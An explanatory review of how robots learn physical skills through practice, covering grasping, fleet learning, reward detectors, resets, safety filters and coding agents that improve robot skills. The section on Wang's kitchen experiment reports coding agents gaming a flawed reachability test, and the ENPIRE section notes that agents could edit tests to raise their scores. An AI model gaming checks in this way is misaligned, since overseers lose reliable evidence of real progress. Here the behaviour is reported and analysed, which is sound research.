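*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) describes seven robot arms at Google that practised lifting about 1,000 different objects out of bins. They made 580,000 attempts, roughly one every five seconds of robot time. Software scored each attempt by checking what changed in the camera image when the arm dropped the object again. People swapped the objects every four hours during the working day and left the arms unattended at night and at weekends. Random movements would hardly ever have lifted anything, so the engineers wrote a crude starting policy that succeeded 15–30% of the time. The final policy succeeded in 96% of attempts on objects it had never practised with.

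Six years later, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presented HIL-SERL. Like its predecessor SERL, which learned simpler tasks, the system learns from demonstrations and practice, but a person also watches the practice and takes over when the arm gets stuck. The researchers trained twelve policies, typically starting each with 20 to 30 demonstrations. Eleven took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train, including pauses and computation, and the twelfth, which threads a timing belt over two pulleys, took six. Each policy then succeeded in all 100 of its test trials, so its true failure rate is probably below 3%. Policies that only imitated people, with at least as many demonstrations, had an average success rate of about 50%.

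The twelve policies took about 24 hours to train in total, a small fraction of what the grasping policy needed. Some of the difference is because each of the twelve learned only one job with one set of parts, while the grasping policy could handle unfamiliar objects.

The rest comes from better use of data. Both systems can learn from old practice because of how they train the critic, the network that estimates the reward still to come. For each stored step, the critic's estimate Q(s, a) moves towards

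r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, γ is the discount rate, and a′ is the action the current policy would choose in the next state, s′. The reward and next state don't depend on which policy chose the action, so the step is still useful months later, even if that policy was much worse than the current one. Methods that can learn only from the current policy's behaviour have to discard such steps.

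However, Kalashnikov and colleagues' policy succeeded only 87% of the time when trained on the 580,000 stored grasps alone. Adding 28,000 grasps made by the policy as it trained raised this to 96%, so less than 5% more data removed over two-thirds of the failures. A critic can overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, and letting the policy try them is the quickest way to find these errors.

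Demonstrations and corrections help the robot find the reward. Luo and colleagues tested HIL-SERL without either on three tasks, and it failed every trial. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it always flipped an object in a pan, fitted a memory module 48% of the time and never assembled a car dashboard. With corrections and about a tenth as many demonstrations, it always succeeded at all three. Corrections probably help more than extra demonstrations because people give them in the situations where the policy goes wrong.

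Pretraining also reduces the amount of practice a robot needs. HIL-SERL's image network had already been trained to recognise objects in photographs, so the arm didn't have to learn to interpret images from scratch. More recent systems start from a model that can already do much of the task.

### Practice on top of a pretrained model

Amin and colleagues call the method behind their laundry-folding robot RECAP. The robot loses one point for every step until it succeeds, and many more if it fails. The value network therefore learns to predict the negative of the number of steps remaining. Suppose it predicts 1,000 remaining steps for a half-folded shirt, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the advantage of its action is +50. If a sleeve slips and the prediction instead rises to 1,100, the advantage is −150.

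RECAP then trains the policy on both good and bad actions, adding "Advantage: positive" to the input if the advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" if it isn't. When the robot is deployed, its input always includes the positive label, so the policy learns from its mistakes without learning to repeat them.

For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 episodes on four robots raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%, with no human corrections. Boxes took more practice, with 600 episodes per round in which the robot worked alone and 360 in which an expert could step in. Output fell after the first round but was double its original level after the second. If every box episode ran to the ten-minute limit, the two rounds took 320 robot-hours. The pretraining data already included tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

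RLT, another method from Physical Intelligence, needs much less practice because it leaves the large model unchanged. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) compress the model's internal features into a short list of numbers called the RL token. A small network takes the robot's position, this token and the large model's proposed movement, and outputs an adjusted movement. Training rewards success but penalises large departures from the proposal. The robot practises only the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of the task, such as inserting a connector into its port.

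Each task began with 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations, followed by 400 to 1,000 practice episodes. In a difficult screw task, success rose from 20% to 65%. The original model could already plug in an Ethernet cable reliably, but the new policy did it faster. Half of its insertions were faster than every human demonstration.

Xu and colleagues report between 15 minutes and 5 hours of practice per task, excluding resets and other overhead. On the Ethernet task, collecting five minutes of practice data took about 40 minutes. Luo and colleagues include this kind of overhead in the hours they report, so RLT's advantage is smaller than it looks.

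Xu and colleagues also gave HIL-SERL the same amount of practice on the Ethernet task, but it failed to learn the task. The failure is surprising because HIL-SERL had learned to insert a USB connector in 2.5 hours. Levine helped to develop both methods, so inexperience with HIL-SERL is an unlikely explanation. The researchers attribute the failure to the number of decisions. At 50 movements a second, the hard part of a task lasts 250 to 1,000 steps, and the critic has to pass the final reward back through all of them. RLT chooses ten movements at a time, which reduces this to 25 to 100 decisions. The practice a task needs thus depends heavily on how engineers set it up, so a figure such as "one to two hours" can't be applied to another experiment.

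### Ninety-six robots

HIL-SERL, RLT and RECAP all rely on an expert to take over the robot in at least some tasks, but supplying an expert for every robot in a large fleet is hard. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI tested whether robots could keep improving without an expert.

Before the fleet took over, experts trained a vision-language-action model on demonstrations of each task, which gave an average success rate of 36.3%. They then corrected the robots while the robots worked, which raised the rate to 81.0%. For phone packing, this second stage produced 978 successful episodes, with people steering in 58% of the frames. At three minutes an episode, that is nearly 30 hours of steering.

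From then on, people only marked episodes as successes or failures, reset the scenes and watched for safety. The software repeated four steps:

1. The robots attempt the task. Successful episodes go into a shared store. The actions in failed episodes never serve as examples.
2. The software turns each camera frame and the robot's joint positions into a list of numbers, so that it can measure how alike two moments are.
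3. It takes about three seconds from near the end of a failed episode and searches every stored success for the most similar stretch. It keeps the ten best matches and adds a second on either side of each.
4. It trains the policy to copy actions from the store, choosing the matched stretches more often. The robots regularly receive the updated policy.

If the lid falls off the phone box, for example, the search finds episodes in which a robot put the lid on properly, and the policy is trained to imitate that part of each episode.

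The third step has to allow for robots that move at different speeds. Let d(i, j) be the difference between frame i of the failure and frame j of a success. The software computes

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[ D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j−2) ]

where D(i, j) is the lowest total difference for matching the failure's frames up to i, with frame i matched to frame j. Each new frame of the failure moves the match forward by one or two frames, so a success at half the speed can still match. The best stretch is the one with the lowest total at the failure's last frame.

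In the fourth step, every short sequence of actions in the store has a priority that starts at 0.5. After each search, the software multiplies all priorities by 0.88 and adds up to 1 for a sequence inside a matched stretch. A new sequence that matches goes to 1.44, while one that doesn't drops to 0.44, so the policy practises the first about three times as often. Sequences that keep matching can reach about 8, and their priority fades once the failures stop.

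This is supervised copying, with no critic and no estimate of how good an action was. But it is closely related to RL. If J is the policy's probability of success, the direction in which to change the weights to raise J fastest is

∇J = J × E[ ∇log π(a₁|o₁) + … + ∇log π(a_T|o_T) | success ]

The terms in the brackets are the changes that would make each action in a successful episode more likely. So copying the current policy's successes improves its chance of success, at least for small updates. In practice the store also contains successes from older versions of the policy, for which the formula holds only approximately. The factor J also explains why the experts had to come first, since a policy that never succeeds has no successes to copy.

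### What the fleet learned

Yu and colleagues tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had contributed no training data. Six people also did each task by remote control.

| Task | Robots in training | Before fleet practice | After | People by remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting two roses and a leaf in a vase | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
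| Plugging in a charger, then unplugging and moving a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Screwing together a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| Mean | | 81.0% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

The improvement on the flowers is a single trial, but the other gains are too large to be due to chance. With 118 successes in 120 trials, the phone-packing policy's true success rate is probably between 94% and 99.5%. This is a good result for a ten-step task that takes two to three minutes, but it falls short of the 99.9% that warehouse customers reportedly want.

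The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks because the people worked by remote control, which is awkward. Their scores on phone packing ranged from 5 to 19 out of 20. Someone packing the box by hand would presumably almost never fail.

Yu and colleagues also report that their method beat RLT and RECAP, which averaged 85.0% and 85.8%. However, they ran RLT on one robot for only 30 to 100 episodes per task, whereas Xu and colleagues used at least 400. They trained RECAP for a single round, with 458 new episodes for phone packing, while the fleet collected thousands. The results therefore don't show that copying successes works better than RL on the same data.

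The success rate for phone packing depended strongly on the size of the fleet:

| Robots | Success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 79.2% |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

Practice with four or eight robots made the policy worse. The smallest fleet ended below the starting policy in all five tasks, although the difference was only two or three trials for the flowers and the T-shirt. With two robots, success at the charging task fell from 60% to 40%. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets collect too few kinds of success to match the failures they encounter. The policy may also have adapted to quirks of the few robots it practised on, which would make it perform worse on the two test robots. Something similar seems to have happened in the earlier stage, when experts corrected a single robot at the charging task. The resulting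 policy succeeded in one of 120 trials on the test robots, compared with 19 before the corrections.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. With 16 robots, copying successes at random instead of searching for matching stretches left the policy worse than before, with 64.2% success at phone packing. Leaving out the extra second on either side of a match reduced success to 57.5%. An engineer who used slightly wrong settings on a new task could easily make the policy worse.

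In the phone-packing results, the failure rate is very roughly two divided by the number of robots. If that pattern continued, reaching a failure rate of one in a thousand would take about 2,000 robots practising for a day. The estimate is shaky because the last two rows of the table are based on only six and two failures, respectively. It's also unclear whether 96 robots could reach the same rate by practising for about 20 days, which would give them about the same total practice. Every robot in the experiment practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets had both more total practice and more varied robots, and the results can't be used to separate the two effects.

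### One day of practice

The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30 with an hour for lunch, or about 6.9 working hours and 660 robot-hours. The fleet completed 9,834 episodes, an average of about four minutes of robot time each. The median episode lasted 3.2 minutes, and most of the remaining time went on resets and other pauses. On average, 65 robots were moving at any moment.

The team recorded 30 faults on 22 robots, or one every 22 minutes. Most were computing or network problems, and nine were hardware failures. In one case, four robots stopped within two minutes because a computer ran out of memory. The control software restarted only the affected robots, so the robots lost only 1.3% of their time to faults. According to a simulation based on the day's records, the fleet would have collected about a quarter fewer episodes if every fault had stopped all the robots for ten minutes. It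 would have collected two-thirds fewer if all the robots had waited for the slowest one before each update.

Large fleets are therefore practical to run, at least for a day at one site, but they need a lot of labour. Someone had to judge an episode and reset a scene about 24 times a minute.

### How much an episode teaches

A label that says only "success" or "failure" contains very little information. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the average information in the label, in bits, is

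H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A success-or-failure label carries an average of 1 bit of information when the success rate p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.12 bits at 98.3%. A better policy therefore learns less from each label, because the outcome is more predictable. A phone-packing episode has about 3,500 time steps but only one label. The day's 9,834 labels contain at most 1.2 kilobytes of information, while the recordings they describe take up around 15 terabytes.

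This explains much of the value of demonstrations and corrections, which supply a good action at every step.

A robot can learn from more than an episode's label, though. The recording also contains the result of every movement, which a critic can use to work out which movements helped. Yu and colleagues get more out of each failure by assuming that the mistake happened in its last few seconds. That is often reasonable, but if the robot puts the phone case in crooked and the lid won't close two minutes later, the search will find examples of closing lids when the policy needed examples of placing cases.

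Failures also become rarer as a policy improves. At a 98.3% success rate, the fleet has to run 60 episodes to find one failure, which takes four robot-hours. At 99.9%, it takes 1,000 episodes and 67 robot-hours. One robot would need more than a week of working days to find each failure, but 96 robots would find one every 42 minutes. Fleets are most useful for improving policies that already rarely fail.

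### What more robots can't speed up

Some learning has to happen in sequence, because the robot must see how one version of the policy does before it can try a better one. Suppose training takes k rounds, each with n episodes, and each episode takes time d from the first movement to the final outcome. With N robots, the total time is

T = k × d × n / N

as long as N is no greater than n. After that, extra robots have nothing to do, and the time stays at k × d.

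A training run of 20 rounds of 500 episodes, close to the number in the 96-robot run, would take one robot 667 hours at four minutes an episode. It would take 96 robots 7 hours and 500 robots 80 minutes. More than 500 wouldn't help, because each round has only 500 episodes. If a robot pruned apple trees and its score were the harvest, one episode would take a year. Twenty rounds would then take 20 years, and adding robots or orchards wouldn't shorten that.

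The company could try more variations each year and need fewer rounds. It could also score the robot on something that shows up sooner, such as the number of buds in spring, but then the robot would learn to produce buds, which may not be the same as producing apples. Tasks involving plugs, boxes or laundry don't have this problem because the result is visible within minutes, but jobs in farming, building maintenance or physical therapy often have it.

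A fleet also needs many copies of the task. Yu and colleagues could set up 96 tables with identical phone boxes, but a robot that has to learn a connector found only in one unfamiliar workshop (threshold B) can't share the practice with 95 others. What matters there is how long one robot needs, and the hour or two that HIL-SERL took is more encouraging than any fleet result. But HIL-SERL needs an expert beside the robot the whole time, and newer methods of this type still rely on people. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts training on each of five tasks with 20 demonstrations and continues with human corrections.

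### New objects and new tasks

Robots would need much less practice if what they learned on one task carried over to the next. The grasping arms could pick up objects they had never practised with, which is good evidence that learning can carry over to new objects. However, they had practised with about 1,000 other objects, and the task was always to lift something out of a bin. Amin and colleagues' robot also practised on a wide variety of items, covering 11 types of laundry, before it folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours.

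Most of the other experiments had far less variety. HIL-SERL's policies recovered when someone moved the motherboard or forced the gripper open, which shows that they hadn't just memorised a path, but these were disturbances to a familiar task. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises HIL-SERL and related methods for not explicitly handling changes in a scene's appearance.

In the 96-robot experiment, the policies also worked on other robots of the same model, so a company could train on some of its robots and install the result on the rest. However, the objects were the same kinds in training and testing. The T-shirts, for instance, were pink, green and blue in both. Each of the five tasks also had its own policy, with its own demonstrations, corrections and fleet practice. If a sixth task took as much work as the fifth, a company would need another 30 hours of expert steering and perhaps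 another day with 96 robots for every product it wanted to pack. That could be worthwhile for a phone that sells in the millions (threshold A), but not for a workshop that makes something different every week.

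## What keeps people in the training loop: rewards, resets, safety and testing

In the 96-robot run, people had to judge an episode and reset a scene about 24 times a minute. Few companies could afford that for thousands of different tasks. In 2026 several groups tried to automate this work and measured how much people still had to do.

### The list from 2019

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, named nine obstacles to using RL outside simulators:

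1. The agent often has to start from fixed logs of how an earlier controller behaved.
2. It gets few samples from the real system.
3. Its observations and actions consist of many continuous numbers.
4. It has to respect safety limits, even while it is learning.
5. It can't observe everything that matters, such as the wear in a pump.
6. Nobody has written down the reward exactly, or the reward has to balance several goals.
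7. The people who run the system want to understand what the policy does.
8. The policy has to choose each action in time for the next control step.
9. Actions, measurements or rewards may arrive late.

Engineers now routinely handle several of these problems on robot arms. Neural networks can process camera images, policies choose 10 to 50 movements a second, and critics can learn from old logs. Samples are still scarce, but demonstrations and pretrained models reduce the number a robot needs. Rewards and safety are the problems that most often still require a person during training.

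Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' list doesn't include resets or supervision. Many of the systems they had in mind, such as data centres and recommender systems, run continuously and never return to a starting state. By contrast, a robot arm that has dropped its plug behind the bench can't continue until someone fetches the plug.

### Rewards: deciding whether an attempt succeeded

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write success detectors for two-armed robots. A person records a few minutes of successes and failures and specifies how accurate and fast the detector must be. An agent then writes a program, tests it on recordings withheld from training, and revises it. To check a zip tie, the program finds the strap and the head in two camera views, because a single view can be misleading, and works out whether the strap passes through the head. To check a pin, it combines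 the camera image with the height of the gripper and the force on it. The agents refine the detector in response to human feedback, and after that they can't change it. Otherwise, they could easily raise their scores by editing the test.

The agents then tried to improve the robots' policies by rewriting the training code and experimenting with imitation, RL and mixtures of the two. Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on tasks that include putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie, but they count an episode as a success if the robot manages the task within eight retries. If the tries were independent, a robot with only a 40% chance of success on each would reach 99% with one attempt and eight retries. They aren't quite independent, since the robot can react to its last mistake, and recovering from mistakes is a useful skill. But the figure can't be compared with the single-attempt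 rates of other experiments.

The agents' target for pin insertion was 50 successes in a row. A policy that fails one episode in 20 has an 8% chance of meeting it, so agents that test many policies will occasionally accept a mediocre one.

A success detector gives only one result per episode. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes FLORA, a system that also learns to measure progress, using five demonstrations. Software tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions. A language model writes short programs that turn these positions into a progress score, and an optimisation algorithm tunes the numbers in each program. FLORA ranks programs higher if their scores rise steadily during the demonstrations.

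Paying a robot for progress can go wrong. If every movement towards the socket earned a reward and moving away cost nothing, the robot could move back and forth forever. FLORA avoids this with a standard technique called potential-based shaping, which replaces the reward r with

r′ = r + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. Suppose φ rises from 0.2 to 0.6 as the plug approaches the socket, then falls back to 0.2. With γ at 1, the robot gains 0.4 on the way there and loses 0.4 on the way back. FLORA also adds bonuses for reaching milestones, so that a robot that drops the object at the last moment still gets some credit for lifting it. The researchers prove that the best policy under their shaped reward is also the best under the original one. But r still comes from a success detector, and if that detector accepts a half-inserted plug, so will the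 policy.

They compared FLORA with pass-or-fail rewards on a real arm, testing each policy 20 times:

| Task | Pass or fail only, 60 min | FLORA, 20 min | FLORA, 40 min | FLORA, 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a box | 0/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Inserting a peg | 8/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Unscrewing a bulb | 0/20 | 0/20 | 3/20 | 9/20 |

With the strongest competing method, a reward model trained on large robot datasets, the arm needed up to 40 minutes for the first two tasks and never unscrewed the bulb. The researchers also reused FLORA's box-opening reward for two unfamiliar boxes. After half an hour of new practice, the arm opened one 18 times out of 20 and the other 17. With the camera turned by almost 45 degrees, it succeeded 15 times. A robot in an unfamiliar workshop (threshold B) would therefore still have to practise, but people might not need to record new demonstrations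 for every variant of a task.

### Resets: preparing the next attempt

The agents in Xiao and colleagues' experiment also wrote programs that reset the scene. To practise inserting a graphics card, the robot locates the motherboard and the slot, pulls the card out, checks from the motor's torque that it has a firm grip, and carries the card back to a starting position. The reset can stop just before the hardest part of the task, so the robot doesn't spend time practising the easy parts.

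A robot can reset its own task when undoing the task is easier than doing it. Pulling a card out takes less precision than pushing it in, but a cut zip tie can't be restored, so someone presumably has to supply new ones. The deeper problem, as Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Find Something You Can't Do*, is that a robot that could restore any scene might already have most of the skills it was supposed to learn.

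Their system, FIND, mostly does without resets by choosing a task that suits whatever scene the last attempt left behind. If the cube is now in the bowl, for example, the robot can practise taking it out. A vision-language model looks at the scene and picks out the feasible tasks from a fixed list. FIND then gives each feasible task a weight

w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where p is the robot's success rate in its last 20 attempts at that task, and ε is a small number that stops any task from disappearing altogether. With three feasible tasks at success rates of 90%, 60% and 50%, the weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so the robot practises the weakest task half the time. After the attempt, the vision-language model compares images from before and after to decide whether it succeeded.

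Across eight tasks on a real robot, the success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. In a six-hour run, the robot completed 456 episodes and a person had to restore the scene 30 times. That is far less work than resetting after every attempt, but someone still had to step in about every 15 episodes, or every 12 minutes on average. People also had to write the list of tasks and specify when each was feasible. The method is better suited to a tabletop, where some tasks undo others, than to an assembly line, where each product moves on.

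*CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that practise without regular resets, found that learning became less efficient as scene resets became rarer, partly because the arm began each new task from an unusual position. Returning only the arm to its usual starting position, which needs no human help, raised one model's success rate by 25 percentage points, or by 10 points when scene resets were an eighth as frequent.

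Resets can waste experience even when they are automatic. Most navigation robots that learn in simulation start a new episode after every collision. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the simulated robot continue until its second collision, so that it could retry the obstacle it had just hit. Each collision still counted as a failure in training. After 50,000 steps, the robot reached its goal in 80% of tests in an unfamiliar environment, compared with 74% under the usual rule. This saved simulator resets rather than human labour, and the extra collisions might damage a real robot.

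### Safety: stopping an action before it does harm

Examples of safety violations can teach an agent to avoid danger, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warned that such examples are likely to be very rare in the logs of a real system. A network trained on those logs may predict with high confidence that an action is safe only because the logs contain no case of it failing.

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, address this with a critic that estimates both the risk of an action and how far to trust that estimate. The risk estimate moves towards

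c + (1 − c) γ Q(s′, a′)

where c is 1 if the action breaks a safety limit and 0 if it doesn't, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated risk of the next action. An action that breaks a limit immediately has a risk of 1. With γ at 0.95, one that is certain to lead to a violation three steps later has a risk of 0.95³, or about 0.86.

For each action, the network outputs four numbers. One of them, m, gives the risk, and the other three give the uncertainty:

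β / (ν(α − 1))

The number ν represents how strongly the evidence supports the risk estimate. It should be low in situations unlike the training data, which makes the uncertainty high. In the USB task, the software blocks an action if its risk is at least 0.65 or its uncertainty is at least 0.45. A separate recovery policy then steers the arm to a safer position and hands back control.

The researchers trained a real arm to plug a USB connector into a motherboard without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas. They ran each method three times, for three hours each time:

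| Method | Unsafe events per run | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| No safety filter | 56 | 71% |
| Earlier risk critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

Using the uncertainty halved the number of unsafe events and also improved the final policy. The second result is encouraging because a safety filter could have slowed learning by blocking useful attempts. But 15 events in three hours is one every 12 minutes, which may be acceptable when the arm is working on a spare motherboard but not when a person is within reach. In separate tests with extra objects and a different cable layout, the critic detected only 57% of unsafe attempts, compared with 82% in familiar conditions.

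People also did much of the work in advance. They recorded 50 successful demonstrations and steered the arm out of near-failures 200 times to train the recovery policy. The researchers then used another 100 recorded attempts, half of them failures, to set the thresholds.

Shithil and Liu don't guarantee that their filter will prevent every violation. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result under stricter assumptions. Their method generates many models of how the robot might respond to its actions, all consistent with the data so far, and accepts only policies that are safe in every one. If at least one model is close enough to the truth, the policy will also be safe on the real robot, meaning that its expected safety cost stays below a limit.

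This can take a very large number of models. If a random model has a probability q of being close enough, engineers need about 3/q models for a 95% chance of including a good one. But q shrinks exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the robot. If a model had a one-in-ten chance of getting each quantity right, two quantities would require 300 models and ten would require 30 billion. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, though the proof doesn't cover those smaller numbers. They also have to assume that, before the robot first moves, the engineers have established at least one safe policy to start from and a limit on how wrong their initial model can be.

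Safety can limit live practice for software agents too. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe strong safety constraints as a recurring feature of real systems, including physical machines, software and recommender systems.

### Supervision: knowing when to step in

A robot arm can be safe and still waste an hour pushing a plug against the wrong side of a socket. In methods such as HIL-SERL, a person watches for this and takes over when it happens. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained software to do much of that watching.

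The software estimates how close the arm is to success, on a scale where 1 means the task is done. A low estimate isn't a good reason to intervene, because the arm may have only just started. The software looks instead for a lack of progress:

R = (1 − V) × [(ε − ΔV₀) + γ(ε − ΔV₁) + γ²(ε − ΔV₂) + …]

V is the current estimate, each ΔV is its change over one recent step, starting with the latest, and ε is the progress the arm should make per step. Suppose ε is 0.02 and, for simplicity, γ is 1. If the estimate has stayed at 0.3 for ten steps, R is 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14. If it has risen by 0.02 at every step, R is zero. When R gets too high, the software searches a memory of past interventions for a similar situation and finds a more promising state that the arm reached later in that episode. A recovery policy then moves the arm towards that state.

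On five real tasks, from inserting a memory module to folding a towel, people controlled the arm for 34.3% of training steps under HIL-SERL and 14.6% with the new software. This reduction in labour is more convincing than the rise in success rate from 81% to 88%, which could be due to chance because each method had only 100 test episodes.

Needing help less often could allow one person to supervise several robots. If three robots needed help independently, two or more would need it at once 27% of the time at the old rate and 6% at the new one. That person would still have to stay in the room. The software also depends on a memory of earlier interventions, so a new kind of task would probably need more human help at first.

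Xiao and colleagues automated a different kind of supervision, the researcher's job of deciding what to try next. Eight coding agents, each with its own robot, shared their code and copied one another's best ideas. Going from one robot to eight cut the time to learn pin insertion from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The robots in the larger group were idle more of the time because the agents were reading each other's work. All three coding systems they tested managed to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and movement varied from trial to trial.

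### A robot that improved for 123 rounds and never finished its task

These experiments automate parts of the training loop for fairly short tasks. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) let coding agents work for several weeks on a longer one. A robot in a simulated kitchen had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of the fridge and move anything already there to another shelf. The task takes about 15 steps, and the robot can't see the condiments when it starts.

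In each round, the robot attempted the task, and software judged every step. Coding agents then examined the failures, including images from the robot's cameras. They could rewrite the robot's skills or find and install other AI models. Before the robot used a new skill, the change had to fix the recorded failure and then do well in fresh scenes and in a task the agents hadn't seen. People could repair what Wang calls the test system (the judging software, the tests, the record of past attempts and the description of the robot), but they weren't allowed to write skills.

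Early on, the judging software reported that the robot was choosing the wrong object, so the agents kept trying to improve how it chose. After people corrected the report to say that no camera could see the target, the agents requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in it, had it repaired, and wrote a skill for looking around. By round 16 the robot was searching for objects it couldn't see.

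By round 123 the test system had accepted 57 changes, but the robot had failed at the fridge task in all 486 attempts. It also failed in all 256 attempts at a simpler task, moving an item to a cabinet. It got an item into the sink in 14 of 230 attempts, but at least one earlier step had failed in nine of those 14 cases. Often the robot had dropped the object and it happened to land in the sink.

### Why the improvements didn't add up

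Wang argues that accepted changes lead to lasting progress only if the agents have a correct description of the failure, can change what needs fixing, and have a test that distinguishes better versions from worse ones. A software developer gets all three with little effort, since a failing test usually shows where the fault is, the fix is in the code, and the test is easy to rerun.

The search skill benefited from a correct description, but a wrong one did lasting damage elsewhere. The judging software counted everything within 0.85 metres of the arm's base as reachable, so the agents satisfied the test by teaching the robot to park almost exactly 0.85 metres from its target. The robot passed the reaching test 276 times this way, but the grasps that followed failed.

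The agents couldn't solve the top-shelf problem with the tools they had, because the robot's vision software could find shelves but couldn't tell which one was on top. They tried to make up for this by adding rules about edges and gaps, until the skill had over 3,000 lines of code and 33 adjustable thresholds. All 27 of their attempts fixed the same one of the two recorded failures but not the other. A small vision-language model picked out the right shelf in all four images that Wang tried, taking about a second for each. The agents installed models of this kind in the late rounds, after a person suggested it, but no skill ever called them.

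The tests often couldn't detect an improvement either. When an old and a new skill gave different results and Wang's system ran the comparison again, the difference failed to reappear in 16 of 36 cases. The length of the task made this worse. Its success rate is

S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

where m is the number of steps and each p is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones have. Because of that "if", the formula holds even when the steps affect one another. With 15 steps at 95% each, the task succeeds 46% of the time. At 99% each, it succeeds 86% of the time. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 1,500 attempts.

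Improving one step's success rate by Δp raises S, the success rate of the whole task, by Δp multiplied by the success rates of all the other steps. Suppose 14 steps each work 80% of the time and an agent raises the remaining one from 50% to 100%. S rises from 2.2% to 4.4%, a difference too small to notice in 20 test runs.

The agents also get little evidence about later steps. In the second half of the experiment, 57% of fridge attempts failed at the first step, and fewer than 3% got past the fourth. As a result, 51 of the 57 accepted changes concerned perception, which comes first. In round 118, the agents improved the robot's grasp, and the improvement carried over to unseen scenes. But none of the next 60 attempts at the three tasks succeeded.

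Wang recommends starting some tests in the middle of the task, much as Yin and colleagues did in training. On a real robot, a person or a reset program would first have to place the robot in front of the open fridge with the mustard in its gripper.

People made 113 repairs to the test system, about two for every change it accepted. Some corrected the description of the robot, which had left out a lift in its torso. Others recovered requests for new models that the system had wrongly recorded as failed attempts. The agents had read those records and concluded that further requests were pointless. When an agent refused to change a skill and explained why, it had often found a real fault in the test system.

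Wang concludes that the agents were rarely the bottleneck. The search skill supports this, but the experiment was a single uncontrolled run in one kitchen layout. The agents' models, the tests and the installed software all changed during it, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A better agent might also have noticed that the robot never used the new vision models.

*ENPIRE* offers some support for Wang's argument from real robots, since its agents did well after people had helped to build and check the detectors and resets. But its tasks were also much shorter. How much repair work people must do in the long run depends on whether each repair also helps with other tasks. A corrected description of the robot's torso will help with every later task, while a better test for "the top shelf" may help only in kitchens. Wang's agents never finished the fridge task, so we can't tell whether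 the next long task would have needed another hundred repairs or only a few.

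## Whether language models can gain physical skills without retraining

In September 2026, an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model released that month, to a cheap robot arm with some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. After five rounds the paintings were astonishingly good, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). If a model can improve at physical tasks without changes to its weights, developers may not have to train it on robots at all. Several groups have since tested the limits of this approach.

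### Movements, programs and notes

A language model could insert our plug by controlling the arm directly, choosing each small movement from the latest camera images. It could also write a program that finds the socket, moves the arm and checks the result, and the program could then run without the model. Or it could save working code and notes from each attempt and read them before the next, including, for example, a note that the plug slips unless the gripper holds it below the collar. Most of the systems below combine these methods.

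In symbols, the model draws its next action a from

π_θ(a | c)

where θ (theta) stands for the model's weights and c for its context, meaning everything in its input: the instruction, the images, the record of earlier actions and any notes. RL improves an agent by changing θ. These systems leave θ alone and change c, or they change a program that the model has written.

This is still closed-loop training, but what the agent learns is stored in text and code instead of weights. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model, but the agent still has to practice. An agent that needs 50 real attempts to find the right rule for gripping a plug also needs 50 resets, and someone or something to judge the results.

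### Direct control

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that earlier language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Success with a pretrained controller is weaker evidence that language models can do without RL, because engineers may have used RL to train the controller, as Figure did in simulation for its walking humanoid.

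Astra is much better at steering a robot arm. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes how the data company Toloka tested it on a two-armed robot. When Astra controlled the movements from camera images, it selected objects successfully 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test.

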